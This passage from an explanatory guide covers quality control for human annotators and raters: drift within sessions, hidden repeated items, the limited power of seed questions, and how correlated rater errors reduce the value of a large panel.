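With the final dataset's mix of labels, this is about 1.6. The students' averages rose from 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, a fairly small change that a batch with more negative tweets could partly explain.

Performance can also vary within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined data from 2,571 people who each labelled 200 images, with 10 attention checks included. One person passed 8 of the checks and was nearly perfect for most of the session, but got worse in the second half before partly recovering. The researchers chose this case because it showed clear drift, so it doesn't show how common drift is. Li and colleagues limited rating sessions to about an hour and required a break of at least 30 minutes, which seems sensible for long proposals too.

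Hidden repeats can help distinguish drift from ordinary inconsistency. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators gave the same label to 61 and 67 of 80 repeated items. Few labels changed to or from "annoying", and for the first annotator the changes in each direction were about equal, which suggests noise more than a shift in standards. The other annotator's use of "annoying" for papers from 2026 rose from 5.6 to 10.0 per cent between two batches labelled on different days. A developer who sees a rise like that should check whether the items or the rater changed.

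Monitoring also needs enough data to identify poor annotators. *Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of labelled car adverts, planned to flag annotators who agreed poorly with both an AI model and their peers. Too few items had labels from several people, so the rule flagged nobody. *Auto-Features* then removed two of the 44 annotator identities based only on their poor agreement with the AI model, and a manual review confirmed that both had misread the task.

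Seed questions have the same limitation. If 10 of a rater's next 200 proposals are seeds and the developer investigates anyone who gets 6 or fewer right, a rater whose accuracy has dropped from 85 to 70 per cent has only a 35 per cent chance of triggering the check. The developer should therefore combine results from several batches and retest everyone whenever the guidelines, the AI tool or the model under review changes.

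### Keeping different kinds of rater

Repeatedly hiring people who agree with current raters, and dropping those who don't, gradually produces a panel that makes the same mistakes. If the errors in raters' scores have an average correlation of *r*, then *n* equally accurate raters provide as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five raters are worth 1.7 independent raters and ten are worth 1.8. No number of them would be worth more than two. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) similarly notes that bias from information that judges share does not shrink as the group grows.

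Managers may not notice the loss, because a panel that agrees looks competent. The Duke article describes research in which people who saw only consultants' areas of expertise preferred a varied group, while people who saw only the consultants' predictions were more willing to trust a group whose predictions were similar.

A developer can avoid this by using seed questions to set a minimum level of accuracy, then choosing people above it who make different mistakes. W and Y would make a better pair than W and someone who misses the same six questions. On real proposals, the developer should also record each dissent and find out later, where possible, who was right. If people like Y keep leaving or failing their reviews while the panel's agreement rises, the developer should check the panel's accuracy with new seed questions from someone outside it.
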